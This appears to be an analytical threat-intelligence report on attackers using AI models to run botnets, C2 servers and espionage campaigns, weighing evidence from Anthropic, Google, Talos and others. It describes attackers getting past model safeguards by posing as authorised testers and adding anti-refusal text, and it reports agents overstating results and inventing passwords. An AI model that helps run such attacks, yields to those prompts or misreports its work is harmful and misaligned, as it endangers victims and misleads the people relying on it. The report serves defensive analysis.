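| Operation | Skill at running it | Skill at programming | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television botnet | Low | Low | A working attack tool, but no reported attack |
| Mining fleet | Intermediate | Novice to intermediate | 582 miners connected at the peak, with payments received |
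| Bulk mail | Intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate | A large platform whose mail failed authentication throughout |

The highest-rated operator's platform had the most obvious technical failure, and the clearest financial success came from the fleet that nobody can tie to AI. None of the three operators could program well. Talos's most impressive examples come from people who were looking for flaws or breaking into systems, so Talos has no case of an expert running a botnet with AI to compare with the beginner's.

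The skill ratings also come from the same files as the results. When an operator's project is full of duplicated scripts and exposed passwords, an analyst will reasonably rate both the project and the operator lower. Some of the connection between skill and results therefore comes from the method itself.

Even a perfect comparison of attackers' results with AI wouldn't show who gained most from it, because Talos couldn't observe what each attacker would have achieved without it. In a hypothetical case, a beginner might go from breaking into no companies to breaking into two with AI, while an expert goes from eight to twelve. The expert gains more additional victims, but the beginner gains a new capability.

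### Why breaking in is more forgiving

Two cases from outside the study show what attackers with limited skill can do with AI. In the first, AWS investigated an attacker, possibly a small group, who had low to medium skill and used at least two commercial AI services. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect the edge of a company's network, in over 55 countries by trying common passwords on login pages that were open to the internet. AWS believes an operation of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. This claim is more convincing for the many custom tools the attacker used to process stolen data than for the password guessing, which criminals had automated long before.

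The attacker's own notes show that he repeatedly failed when he tried anything beyond the simplest routes. He couldn't debug a failed attack or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan, so he moved on to easier victims.

The OALABS case is harder to reconcile with Talos's conclusion. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the attacker gave Claude mostly vague orders and let it find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He breached at least 14 companies, a substantial result for someone who seems to have lacked most of the necessary skills. He was also careless enough to ask Claude for help with his CV, which contained his full name and location, according to Help Net Security. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

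One explanation is that attackers can tolerate far more failure when breaking in than when running infrastructure, because another break-in attempt takes almost no effort. A French-speaking attacker in the Talos study used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a tool for stealing passwords and keys. He collected data from 54 targets on a list of 9,180 entries, or about 0.6%. The mining operator's attempts on one of the two file-sharing programs succeeded on 68 of more than 8,800 machines, or about 0.8%.

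AI lets an unskilled attacker make up for lack of skill by trying many targets and moving on from the hard ones. That is of little use when the operator's own C2 or mail server, which has to work every day, breaks and the operator has to find out why, for example, its signatures are invalid. The exception would be infrastructure simple enough for the operator to discard and have the AI rebuild. Bandcampro's eight-computer botnet came close to that.

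Criminals' own complaints suggest, too, that the help depends on skill. Hughes and colleagues, who have extended their study of underground forums to July 2026, found that newcomers still struggle to get anything useful out of AI coding tools. Since January, forum users have also complained much more about technical debt, the shortcuts and poorly understood code that build up and make a program hard to change. The researchers acknowledge that those who use AI most effectively may have the least reason to post about it.

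### Skill with AI or skill with computers?

An operator can be good at directing an AI without knowing much about security. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tried to separate the two abilities. They followed 41 participants in a 24-hour university hacking contest with 17 challenges and gave them access to an AI assistant.

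Of the participants with little security knowledge but plenty of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither security knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. Two of the three people with reasonable security knowledge but little AI experience also solved at most one. Knowing how to use AI seems to be something that can partly replace knowing about security.

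These percentages come from small groups, since only 22 of the 41 participants had little security knowledge. The measure of AI experience is also awkward, because the researchers asked how many security challenges participants had solved with AI. The people they counted as experienced had therefore already succeeded at this sort of task, so their success here is not very surprising.

The chat logs show more clearly what security knowledge adds. An expert who reviewed some of them found that on the harder challenges, participants without this knowledge got stuck in "rabbit holes", where they and the AI kept refining an approach that could never work. Stronger participants pointed out things they had noticed themselves, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies, which steered the AI towards a plausible approach. The bulk-mail operator did something similar when he questioned a perfect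 delivery rate.

The same contest also produced evidence that the human may be the weaker part of a human-AI team. Tang and colleagues ran several agents on the challenges without human guidance. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $95 in model access. All the models dated from 2025 or earlier. If agents can direct themselves this well, an operator's skill should matter less as agents improve.

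An agent solving a hacking contest challenge knows at once whether it has succeeded, because the challenge ends when it submits a hidden piece of text. An agent maintaining a server gets no such signal unless somebody arranges one. Bandcampro's agent reported success when no bots were connected. An operator can fix this by telling the agent to count the connected bots before it reports back, but only if the operator knows to check.

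### What Anthropic's weak correlation measures

Guru and colleagues gave each of 832 banned accounts a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm they sought, and the actual or potential impact. Technical sophistication normally counts towards the total, so they removed it before measuring how closely it tracked the rest of the score.

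Sophistication and the rest of the score had a correlation of r = 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in sophistication therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

They also report that removing sophistication barely changes the ranking of accounts. The top six stay in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 accounts is 0.96. This is a useful check that the scores don't depend heavily on the sophistication component, but it isn't evidence that skill is unimportant to attackers. Removing any component with little influence on the total would have the same effect.

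Guru and colleagues state that Anthropic's scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. Each score adds its factors instead of multiplying them as traditional risk formulas do, so a zero for one factor does not make the whole score zero. For example, a hypothetical account that gets 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact scores 60 by addition but 0 by multiplication. The researchers chose addition so that someone who builds working malware still stands out before there is any sign of a victim.

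The case of the television operator shows how the two approaches can diverge. The operator had a malicious purpose, a working attack tool written by a model and apparent control of nearly 2,000 devices. Under Anthropic's method, the case would presumably count as serious. Talos also takes it as evidence that people with little technical understanding can get malicious tools from a model. But Talos adds that the operator had to keep persuading the model to fix the tool, and could start making money from attacks only if the model complied. This dependence makes a successful attack less likely, though the case is no less concerning. A company deciding which accounts to investigate needs to know how concerning each case is, but estimating how many attacks will result requires judging how likely they are to succeed.

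Three other things could lower the correlation. Experts may ask for less help because they can do more of the work themselves, which would reduce the points for the model's contribution. Anthropic judges skill from what people do with Claude, so a beginner whose agent writes competent code may look more capable than they are. The sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic caught. If the most skilled attackers avoid detection or use other models, the range of skill in the data is narrower than among attackers in general, which usually weakens a correlation.

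Guru and colleagues conclude that the people who get the most uplift from AI are not necessarily the more sophisticated ones. Their score can't establish this, because it does not compare what people achieved with AI to what they would have achieved using other tools. The conclusion may still be true, and the OALABS case supports it.

They also argue that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They use "orchestration" to mean building a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to divide work, so that it can carry an attack through many stages by itself. But building a scaffold that works takes technical skill. The Turkish-speaking miner could manage several servers and hundreds of hacked machines, but wanted this kind of system and apparently never got it running. Better models may soon write most of the scaffold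 themselves. The operator would then mainly need to specify what the system should do and recognise when it isn't doing it.

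## How common is this use among attackers?

There is no reliable figure for the share of attackers who use AI, let alone the share who use it to run infrastructure. In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He may well be right, but this is an assumption, and "some capacity" could include anything from translating an email to rebuilding a botnet.

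The most detailed numbers come from the study of banned Claude accounts by Guru and colleagues. It shows what attackers used AI for, although its categories fit infrastructure work badly. It can't show how many attackers use AI, because everyone in the study did.

### From banned accounts to techniques

The study covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify what the user had done, and they don't say how many they left out. Someone who works with a coding agent for weeks leaves much more detail than someone who asks three questions in a chat window, which may partly explain why 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code.

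The researchers summarized each account's activity, identified the attack techniques described in the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. This produced 13,873 observations. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 "tactics", which are goals such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. C2 is one of these tactics, while acquiring infrastructure is a technique under another, preparing resources for an attack.

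That is an average of 16.7 observations per account, while the median account used 16 distinct techniques. These numbers are so close that the study seems to have counted most techniques about once per account, no matter how often the user returned to them. Someone who asked for one C2 script could therefore look much the same in the data as someone who had Claude manage a server every day for three months.

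The number of techniques someone uses is also a weak indicator of how dangerous they are. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that received the maximum risk score, used 30, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

### Mostly building, rarely moving through networks

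| What the user sought Claude's help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or evading security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |
| Acquiring infrastructure | Not stated |
| Command and control | Not stated |

Developing capabilities (574 accounts) was more than ten times as common as "lateral movement" (54 accounts), which means moving from one hacked computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly use models to prepare for attacks, and much less to make decisions inside a live network.

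Part of the gap would exist without AI, because anyone can ask for malware, but only someone who has already broken into a network can ask for help moving through it. To know whether attackers are reluctant to use AI at that stage, we would need to know how many of the 832 reached it.

The first four rows of the table are the study's four most common techniques. Acquiring infrastructure is not among them, so at most 54.9% of the accounts used Claude for it, and the true share could be far lower.

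A published share for C2 would be hard to interpret anyway. The researchers classed more than half of the accounts under collecting data from a computer, yet they say few users worked inside live networks. Most likely, many users asked Claude to write malware that collects data, and the researchers recorded what the malware was meant to do. Nearly all malware also needs a way to contact its operator, so a high C2 share might mean only that many people wrote malware.

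ATT&CK also has no good place for upkeep, because it catalogues what attackers do to victims and what they prepare beforehand. For example, bandcampro's agent spent an afternoon finding out why eight computers had not reconnected. That kind of work matters most here, but no ATT&CK technique corresponds to it.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues report that 33.5% of accounts were rated medium risk or higher in the first six months of the study and 56.1% in the second six months. The ratings come from a risk score that gives up to 35 points for threat, up to 35 for the model's contribution and up to 30 for impact, according to the version of the study on Anthropic's research site. The points for the model's contribution also depend on how risky the interface was, and coding agents and direct programming access score highest. An account can score up to 70 with no points for impact,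 and it loses no points if the attacker could have got the same result without AI.

The increase is probably less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the users rated "medium or higher" seem to have been rated medium. An earlier version of the analysis, published by the telecoms company Verizon, covered 793 of Anthropic's banned users. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a blog post by the security professional Juan Carlos Munera, reports that fewer than 1% of them rated high or critical, which is at most seven people. If the full study used the same cut-offs, almost all of the rise came from accounts that would previously have rated low.

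Users' requests changed less than their ratings did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Requests for help identifying the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help developing capabilities fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%. These changes suggest more work inside victims' networks, as Guru and colleagues say. But a small increase in scores can move many accounts past a cut-off if they were just below it.

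Better detection by Anthropic may also explain some of the increase, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Claude also improved during the year, and an account can get more points for the same request when the model is more capable. A shift towards coding agents could have the same effect, although the study found no significant difference in risk between people who used agents and people who used only the chat window.

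The researchers report only one change in infrastructure work. In the second half of the year, they saw more specialised users building C2 infrastructure, tools for exploiting software flaws, and malware for controlling computers remotely, but they give no number. Since capability development as a whole became less common, casual users may have been writing less malware while a smaller, more committed group took on C2. The researchers may also have noticed a few striking accounts.

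### Fifty-five programs that already do it

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual data breach study covers more than 22,000 breaches. Its headline figures on attackers' use of AI are based on users Anthropic banned rather than on those breaches, so they do not independently confirm Anthropic's results.

For each technique that users sought AI help with, Verizon counted the known malware that already used it. The median was 55 examples, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Less than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with at most one known example.

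This rough comparison with existing tools, which the risk score leaves out, suggests that AI mostly provided throughput uplift, at least for attackers who could have obtained one of those 55 programs and made it work. In a passage quoted by CGTN (2026), the full report calls AI's main impact "currently operational", meaning that AI automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. The report also warns that this assessment may be obsolete. The data predate Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially released only to selected organisations for defensive work.

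The finding is less reassuring for infrastructure than it looks, because an AI agent could take over the whole job of running a C2 server without using a technique that Verizon would count as rare. Operators have run these servers for decades, and attackers want help with them because the work is tedious or they can't do it themselves, not because the technique is new.

### Google's cases

Google reports on attackers' use of AI every few months. It can see misuse of its own Gemini models, and its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at companies, so it sometimes sees both the attacker's requests and the victim's network. It should therefore be better placed than Anthropic to say how common AI use is, but it mainly publishes individual cases and rarely gives counts to support its general statements.

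The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) contains the clearest example of infrastructure work. APT27, a hacking group linked to China, used Gemini to speed up development of an application for managing a fleet of devices. Google thinks the application was probably for a relay network, which spies use to hide where their traffic comes from. The application was set up to pass traffic through three machines in turn, rather than the one an ordinary privacy service would use, and it supported routers and mobile internet devices.

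This partly fills a gap in Cisco Talos's study, which had no expert running a botnet with AI. An established espionage group can presumably write its own management software, so Gemini probably provided throughput uplift. Google doesn't say how much time the group saved or whether the application ever managed a working network.

The same report says that attackers most often use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Diagnosing faults seems to be the least routine part of an operator's job, so this use could matter more for infrastructure than the malware writing that dominates Anthropic's data. That depends on what the attackers were troubleshooting, which Google describes only as tasks throughout an attack.

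Google's September report, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, adds two cases, both described in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In one, an attacker who had taken over an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. AI agents managed the scanning, fixed faults and kept changing the addresses the traffic came from. The attacker worked from the victim's own cloud systems, so they had little to rent and needed nothing to last beyond the day. AI agents seem well suited to such short-lived infrastructure, since most of the work is setting it up.

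The other case is an exposed C2 server that contained instruction and memory files for AI agents. Soon after Google detected it, the exposed directory turned into a dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. The files are good evidence that the operator used agents, but weaker evidence of which jobs the agents did. The server's main purpose seems to have been handling stolen data rather than controlling hacked machines.

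Google has used stronger language over the year. In February, it wrote of "productivity gains" in finding targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, it was writing of "industrial-scale application". In September, it described a "gradual maturation" and had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. According to the title of the November report, AI agents' activity has crossed "a significant threshold".

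The main evidence for that threshold was one exposed server, whose software found flaws in popular web applications and attacked them without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). One server is enough to show that this has happened for the first time, but it is almost no evidence of how common it is.

### Who goes uncounted

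AI companies and incident responders each see only part of how attackers use AI. Anthropic sees what a user asks Claude to do, but usually not what happens afterwards on the user's own servers or in a victim's network. Incident responders, who are called in after an attack, see the damage but rarely the attacker's conversations with a model. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) says that much of attackers' AI use happens on their own infrastructure, where the company's investigators can't observe it directly. It still concludes that attackers began using AI routinely in 2025.

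Detection probably skews the results most for infrastructure. A request for malware that disables antivirus software looks malicious, but a question about why a server keeps dropping connections looks like one that thousands of honest administrators ask every day. An attacker who uses Claude only for server maintenance is therefore less likely to be banned and to appear among the 832. If so, the study understates how often attackers get help with upkeep, though nobody can say by how much.

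Counting accounts creates errors in the other direction. Guru and colleagues treat each account as an "actor", but one person can open several, especially after a ban. The same person may also use Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, so adding up the companies' figures would count some attackers more than once. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider monitors them, would not appear in the companies' figures.

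These problems also weaken the study's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Its evidence is that a larger share of accounts were rated medium risk or higher, which could happen even if the number of attackers stayed the same. To show that the number grew, the study would need at least a count of all accounts banned in each period and a way to adjust for changes in how hard Anthropic was looking.

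Spamhaus counted almost 15,000 botnet C2 servers in the first half of 2026, against a handful of publicly documented cases in which an AI agent helped run one. But a server that an agent configured can look the same from outside as one that a person configured, so we can't tell from the count how many operators had an agent's help. Computers that police seize from operators would make a better sample, because many should still contain session logs. That sample would leave out operators the police hadn't caught, but it wouldn't depend on an AI company having noticed the misuse first.

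## Can AI coordinate a whole campaign with little human direction?

Bandcampro's agent managed eight hacked computers, and he told it what to do next. Software that ran a campaign with little human direction would have to decide what needs doing, divide the work into tasks, assign them and check the results. In the most ambitious cases so far, one AI agent assigns tasks to others.

AI can coordinate hacked machines, as it did for bandcampro, or other AI agents. The two are easy to confuse because terms like "fleet" are used loosely. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), "fleet" means thirteen AI agents in one case and ten rented servers in another. But a campaign can involve one without the other, since an attacker can direct a large group of AI agents from a single laptop, and a botnet of a million machines may involve no AI.

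Some attackers have a lead agent send other agents to work on computers that the attackers have already hacked. One agent might search a server for passwords while another goes through a database. But these attackers may want only the data on the machines, whereas a botnet's operator wants to keep control of them, so a campaign can need a lot of coordination and very little infrastructure.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

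In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It later gave the campaign the maximum risk score in its study of banned accounts.

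The group built a scaffold around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the scaffold used Claude to break the attack into small jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password. It then gave these jobs to other instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be doing authorised security tests. The scaffold kept a record of each attack, so it could work on several targets at once and resume after a break. Most of the hacking tools were open-source programs that anyone can download.

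People approved the important steps. They decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the case estimates that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six such decision points. The full report gives times for two typical jobs:

| Job | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
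| Finding a weakness and using it to break in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the short times came from the same jobs, and the long times did too, the operator accounted for about 3% to 5% of the time spent on these jobs.

Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Bandcampro's agent also reported success too early, but such errors could do more damage in a system like GTG-1002's, because other agents can act on a false report.

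### What the 80 to 90% leaves out

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the campaign's "tactical" work, based on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. These are good evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence of how much of the work AI did, because an agent that tries a thousand wrong passwords makes far more requests than one that tries the right password first.

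Anthropic also corrected the request rate in its announcement. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then a day later changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A few agents working in parallel could easily produce that rate.

The announcement drops the word "tactical" and credits AI with 80% to 90% of the whole campaign. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the news site CyberScoop that building the scaffold was the hardest part and that people had done it. The site's article, *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, also lists setting up servers among the scaffold's functions. Little else is public about the campaign's infrastructure, but this detail suggests that software written in advance did much of the setup, rather than an agent deciding what to rent.

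Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. This roughly fits Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10% to 20% of the effort, which would let each person do the work of five to ten if their time was the only constraint. Klein's figure is at the top of that range if he was thinking of a single operator. Neither figure includes the time spent building the scaffold, which matters less the more targets the group uses it on.

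The attackers' working hours may be the most telling evidence of how much human direction the campaign needed. Klein told CyberScoop that they mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. An AI that needed little direction could have carried on overnight. One likely reason it didn't is that Claude couldn't start testing a target's systems until someone had reviewed its list of them. The scaffold let the operators do much more during working hours, but it doesn't seem to have done much without them.

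### The missing evidence

Published reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that others can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized the omission and said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, also criticized the omission.

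Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps them protect themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but raised a more fundamental problem. Nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done just as well. Measuring uplift requires that comparison. Klein's reference to a team of ten doesn't provide it, because he didn't say what tools the team would have had. This omission matters more because the attackers relied on open-source tools, many of which already automate scanning and password testing.

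Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected the claims were a marketing exercise. Anthropic benefits from appearing to have a powerful model and vigilant investigators, but if it had only wanted to advertise the model, it would have had little reason to disclose that the model made up passwords.

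Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. They may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at the job than anything else they had.

The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate of a quantity it hasn't precisely defined, based on data that outsiders haven't seen. None of these objections shows that the campaign didn't happen.

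### The spies who automated their infrastructure

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases. For one of them, GTG-20006, another company has described what appears to be the same operation from the victims' side. GTG-20006 is also the best evidence of a capable attacker using AI to run infrastructure.

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government bodies, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. (CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes all of these as hit, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appear only in the group's plans.)

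The group's AI workflows researched and registered domains, configured the servers that sent phishing emails, sent the emails, and monitored the C2 channels for newly hacked machines. These tasks are much of the work of keeping infrastructure running, and bandcampro had to ask for them one at a time. In the group's campaign, people stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' written instructions.

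Other agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When one did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and were supposed to repeat this until it went undetected. The new version then went onto disposable servers, from which victims' computers downloaded it. Conti had paid several people to do this sort of work.

Anthropic argues that this makes defenders lose time, "at least in theory". It doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt anything, how long a rebuild took or how often it worked. In one passage, it describes the agents noticing a detection and starting to rebuild by themselves, but in another it describes the attacker using Claude to find and change whatever the security product had recognised, which could mean that a person started each round.

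Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published in July 2026, covers the group's attacks on people using Wi-Fi in hotels and similar places. Anthropic says it saw the same method. Microsoft writes that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations but doesn't say which parts. Much of what it reports about how the operators ran their infrastructure is about an ordinary web control panel.

The panel lists the hacked computers by country and network, and lets operators browse files, assign tasks and update the malware. It also checks whether the relays and the servers that deliver malware are working. When operators change the relays, the panel sends the new list to every connected machine. Operators can build new versions of the malware with a step-by-step form. Several operators can have their own accounts, so the group probably expected more than one person to use the panel.

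The two accounts are compatible if the group used conventional software for repetitive work and AI for jobs that needed more judgement, such as researching domains and disguising malware. That division would make sense, because checking whether a server responds takes only a few lines of code, and an AI agent would be slower and cost more. AI may also have written the panel, but neither company reports this. Microsoft suspects AI assistance only in the code of one malware program. It thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its account isn't fully independent of Anthropic's.

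Anthropic also mentions scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access to cloud accounts and copied victims' files with no human involvement. These jobs may not have used AI while they ran, either. Once a person or a model has written a script to renew a login every hour, a computer can run it indefinitely without a model, so the absence of a person doesn't show that an AI was making the decisions.

### Thirteen agents on a schedule

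GTG-10007 goes further in using AI to manage AI. Anthropic describes it as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic reports that it stole data from an education-technology company and a Southeast Asian government agency, and gained access to a retailer's live systems.

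The operators routinely used a lead agent to split work among many subagents running in parallel. This work included exploring potential targets and "post-exploitation", meaning whatever attackers do after they get into a system.

The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords, progress and standing instructions between sessions. This reduces the memory problem that caused bandcampro's agent to lose a promising break-in. Dividing the work among subagents should help too, since each one needs only the information for its own part.

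Some of the group's automation kept working while the group was away, which GTG-1002's apparently did not. Thirteen agents collected material on a schedule from social media and public websites, including American military and government sites. They sent some of their traffic through commercial proxies. Another system summarised and scored what they found, then sent digests to a portal for people to read.

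This is the clearest example of unattended AI agents in Anthropic's report and one of the least intrusive activities, because the agents collected documents that anyone could read. Mistakes did the group little harm, since the agents could collect a missed page on the next run and a bad summary would waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. But an unattended agent that changed a C2 server's address by mistake could cut the operator off from every bot.

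The group also had agents continuously look for flaws in security products and network devices. The agents studied the software, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tried that code on copies in the group's own lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The lab copies let the agents check whether a result was real, which GTG-1002's agents often couldn't do. The group also told the agents that searched for flaws in parallel to require evidence. Another criminal in the same report, GTG-50020, had his system retest each finding for working access before adding it to the results. Made-up results were a serious obstacle in September 2025, but attackers have since found ways to catch some of them automatically.

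How much the operators did during actual break-ins is less clear. Anthropic writes that they focused their hands-on work "exclusively" on victims in China, yet the group also took citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. Either the automated workflows took those records with little human help, which would be the most important fact about the case, or "exclusively" is too strong. No other company has published its own account of GTG-10007, so Anthropic's can't be checked against another.

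### A botnet controller that consults a model

*ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026 by Joe Security, a company that sells malware analysis tools, describes a peer-to-peer botnet for Linux devices. This botnet is closer to what people probably imagine an AI-run botnet to be. The same program can run as an ordinary bot or as the controller, and only the controller uses AI.

The controller gathers counts of its bots and information about the computer it runs on, such as which programs are running and how much memory and disk space they use. It sends this to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through a service run by the chipmaker Nvidia. The request includes text meant to keep the model from refusing. The controller then queues any proposed actions it finds in the reply.

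Some low-impact actions, such as writing to a log or saving a note for later, can happen automatically. Others wait for the operator, including running commands, changing files, logging in to another server and compiling code already in the program. According to Cyber Security News' *ToxNetV2 Linux Botnet Uses NVIDIA AI*, the analysts found no evidence that the malware could write new code, compile it, distribute it and replace its existing bots. When the model suggests restarting a worker program, the controller only records the request.

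The headline of Antipov (2026), *Новый Linux-ботнет ToxNetV2 доверил управление сервером языковой модели* ("New Linux botnet ToxNetV2 entrusted control of its server to a language model"), emphasizes the model's control. But Antipov writes in the article that the botnet can't yet be called fully autonomous and that a human keeps final control.

That control may be looser than it sounds, because the operator's approval command runs everything in the queue and then clears it. An operator who logs in to find twenty proposals could read each one, or could approve them all unread. Human approval limits the AI only as far as the human pays attention, and people who want software to do their tedious work may not review its proposals carefully.

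The model also receives little useful information. A count of bots can show that some have disappeared but not why. Most of the information sent to the model concerns the health of the controller's own computer, and an ordinary monitoring program could handle a problem like a full disk.

Joe Security examined the ToxNetV2 program rather than a botnet in use. It gives no count of infected devices and no record of what the model proposed or the operator approved. The analysis therefore shows that somebody has connected a model to a botnet's controls, but not that doing so helped.

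A second botnet instead uses a model to help it evade defences on infected machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* describes the botnet, which its seller advertised in August 2026 for $200 to $950, with the AI feature in the most expensive package. The feature uses Grok, a model from xAI, to assess an infected computer and choose from a fixed set of ways to stay on it and avoid notice. If the model doesn't respond, the malware chooses by itself, which suggests that the model is useful but not essential. The account comes from the seller's own advertising and documentation, which are weak evidence that the product works.

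### Which decisions people kept

| Case | What AI coordinated | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Subagents carrying out break-ins | Built the scaffold, chose targets, approved attacks and data theft, checked results |
| GTG-20006 | Phishing, domains, hosting, C2 monitoring, malware rebuilding | Made each targeting decision, revised the workflows |
| GTG-10007 | Subagents exploring and working inside targets, and scheduled collection | Developed the workflows, used their output, took part in break-ins |
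| ToxNetV2 | Proposed actions for a botnet controller | Approved the higher-impact actions |

In its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they stole, and reviewing results. These decisions take little time compared with the rest of the work, so they barely count in an estimate based on the amount of activity. But they determine whether a campaign is worth running, since even an efficient break-in gains a spy agency little if it targets the wrong ministry.

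People may keep these jobs for different reasons. They review results because the models make mistakes, so they should need to review less as the models improve or attackers build better checks. Choosing a target depends on what the attacker wants, and a more accurate model won't necessarily have that information. Collecting a ransom involves negotiating with a victim and moving money without being caught, which an attacker might not want to delegate even to a competent human.

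Some operations have already run with less human supervision than GTG-1002. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. But Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Greater autonomy let attackers do more with less labour, but it didn't reliably make each attack more serious.

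These cases can't show how far attackers could go with the strongest current models, because Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered. They also aren't typical of how attackers use AI, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

### Mostly break-ins

In these cases, AI mostly coordinated intrusions. GTG-1002's agents scanned targets, broke in and sorted stolen data. GTG-10007's agents did similar work, and also did research and collected public documents. Neither case provides much evidence of AI renting servers, replacing lost relays or keeping hacked machines connected for long. In GTG-20006, AI did a substantial part of the infrastructure work, though people had built the workflows and a conventional panel could manage the machines. ToxNetV2 is entirely about infrastructure, but there is no record of what it achieved.

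Part of this imbalance comes from what the companies report, since a break-in at a ministry makes a better case study than a renewed domain. But targets may also be easier to divide among agents than infrastructure is. An attacker can give thirty targets to thirty agents, and if one agent fails, the others can carry on. Servers, relays and bots depend on one another, so agents working on them separately can undo each other's changes. Even bandcampro's single agent set up a new server that clashed with the old one.

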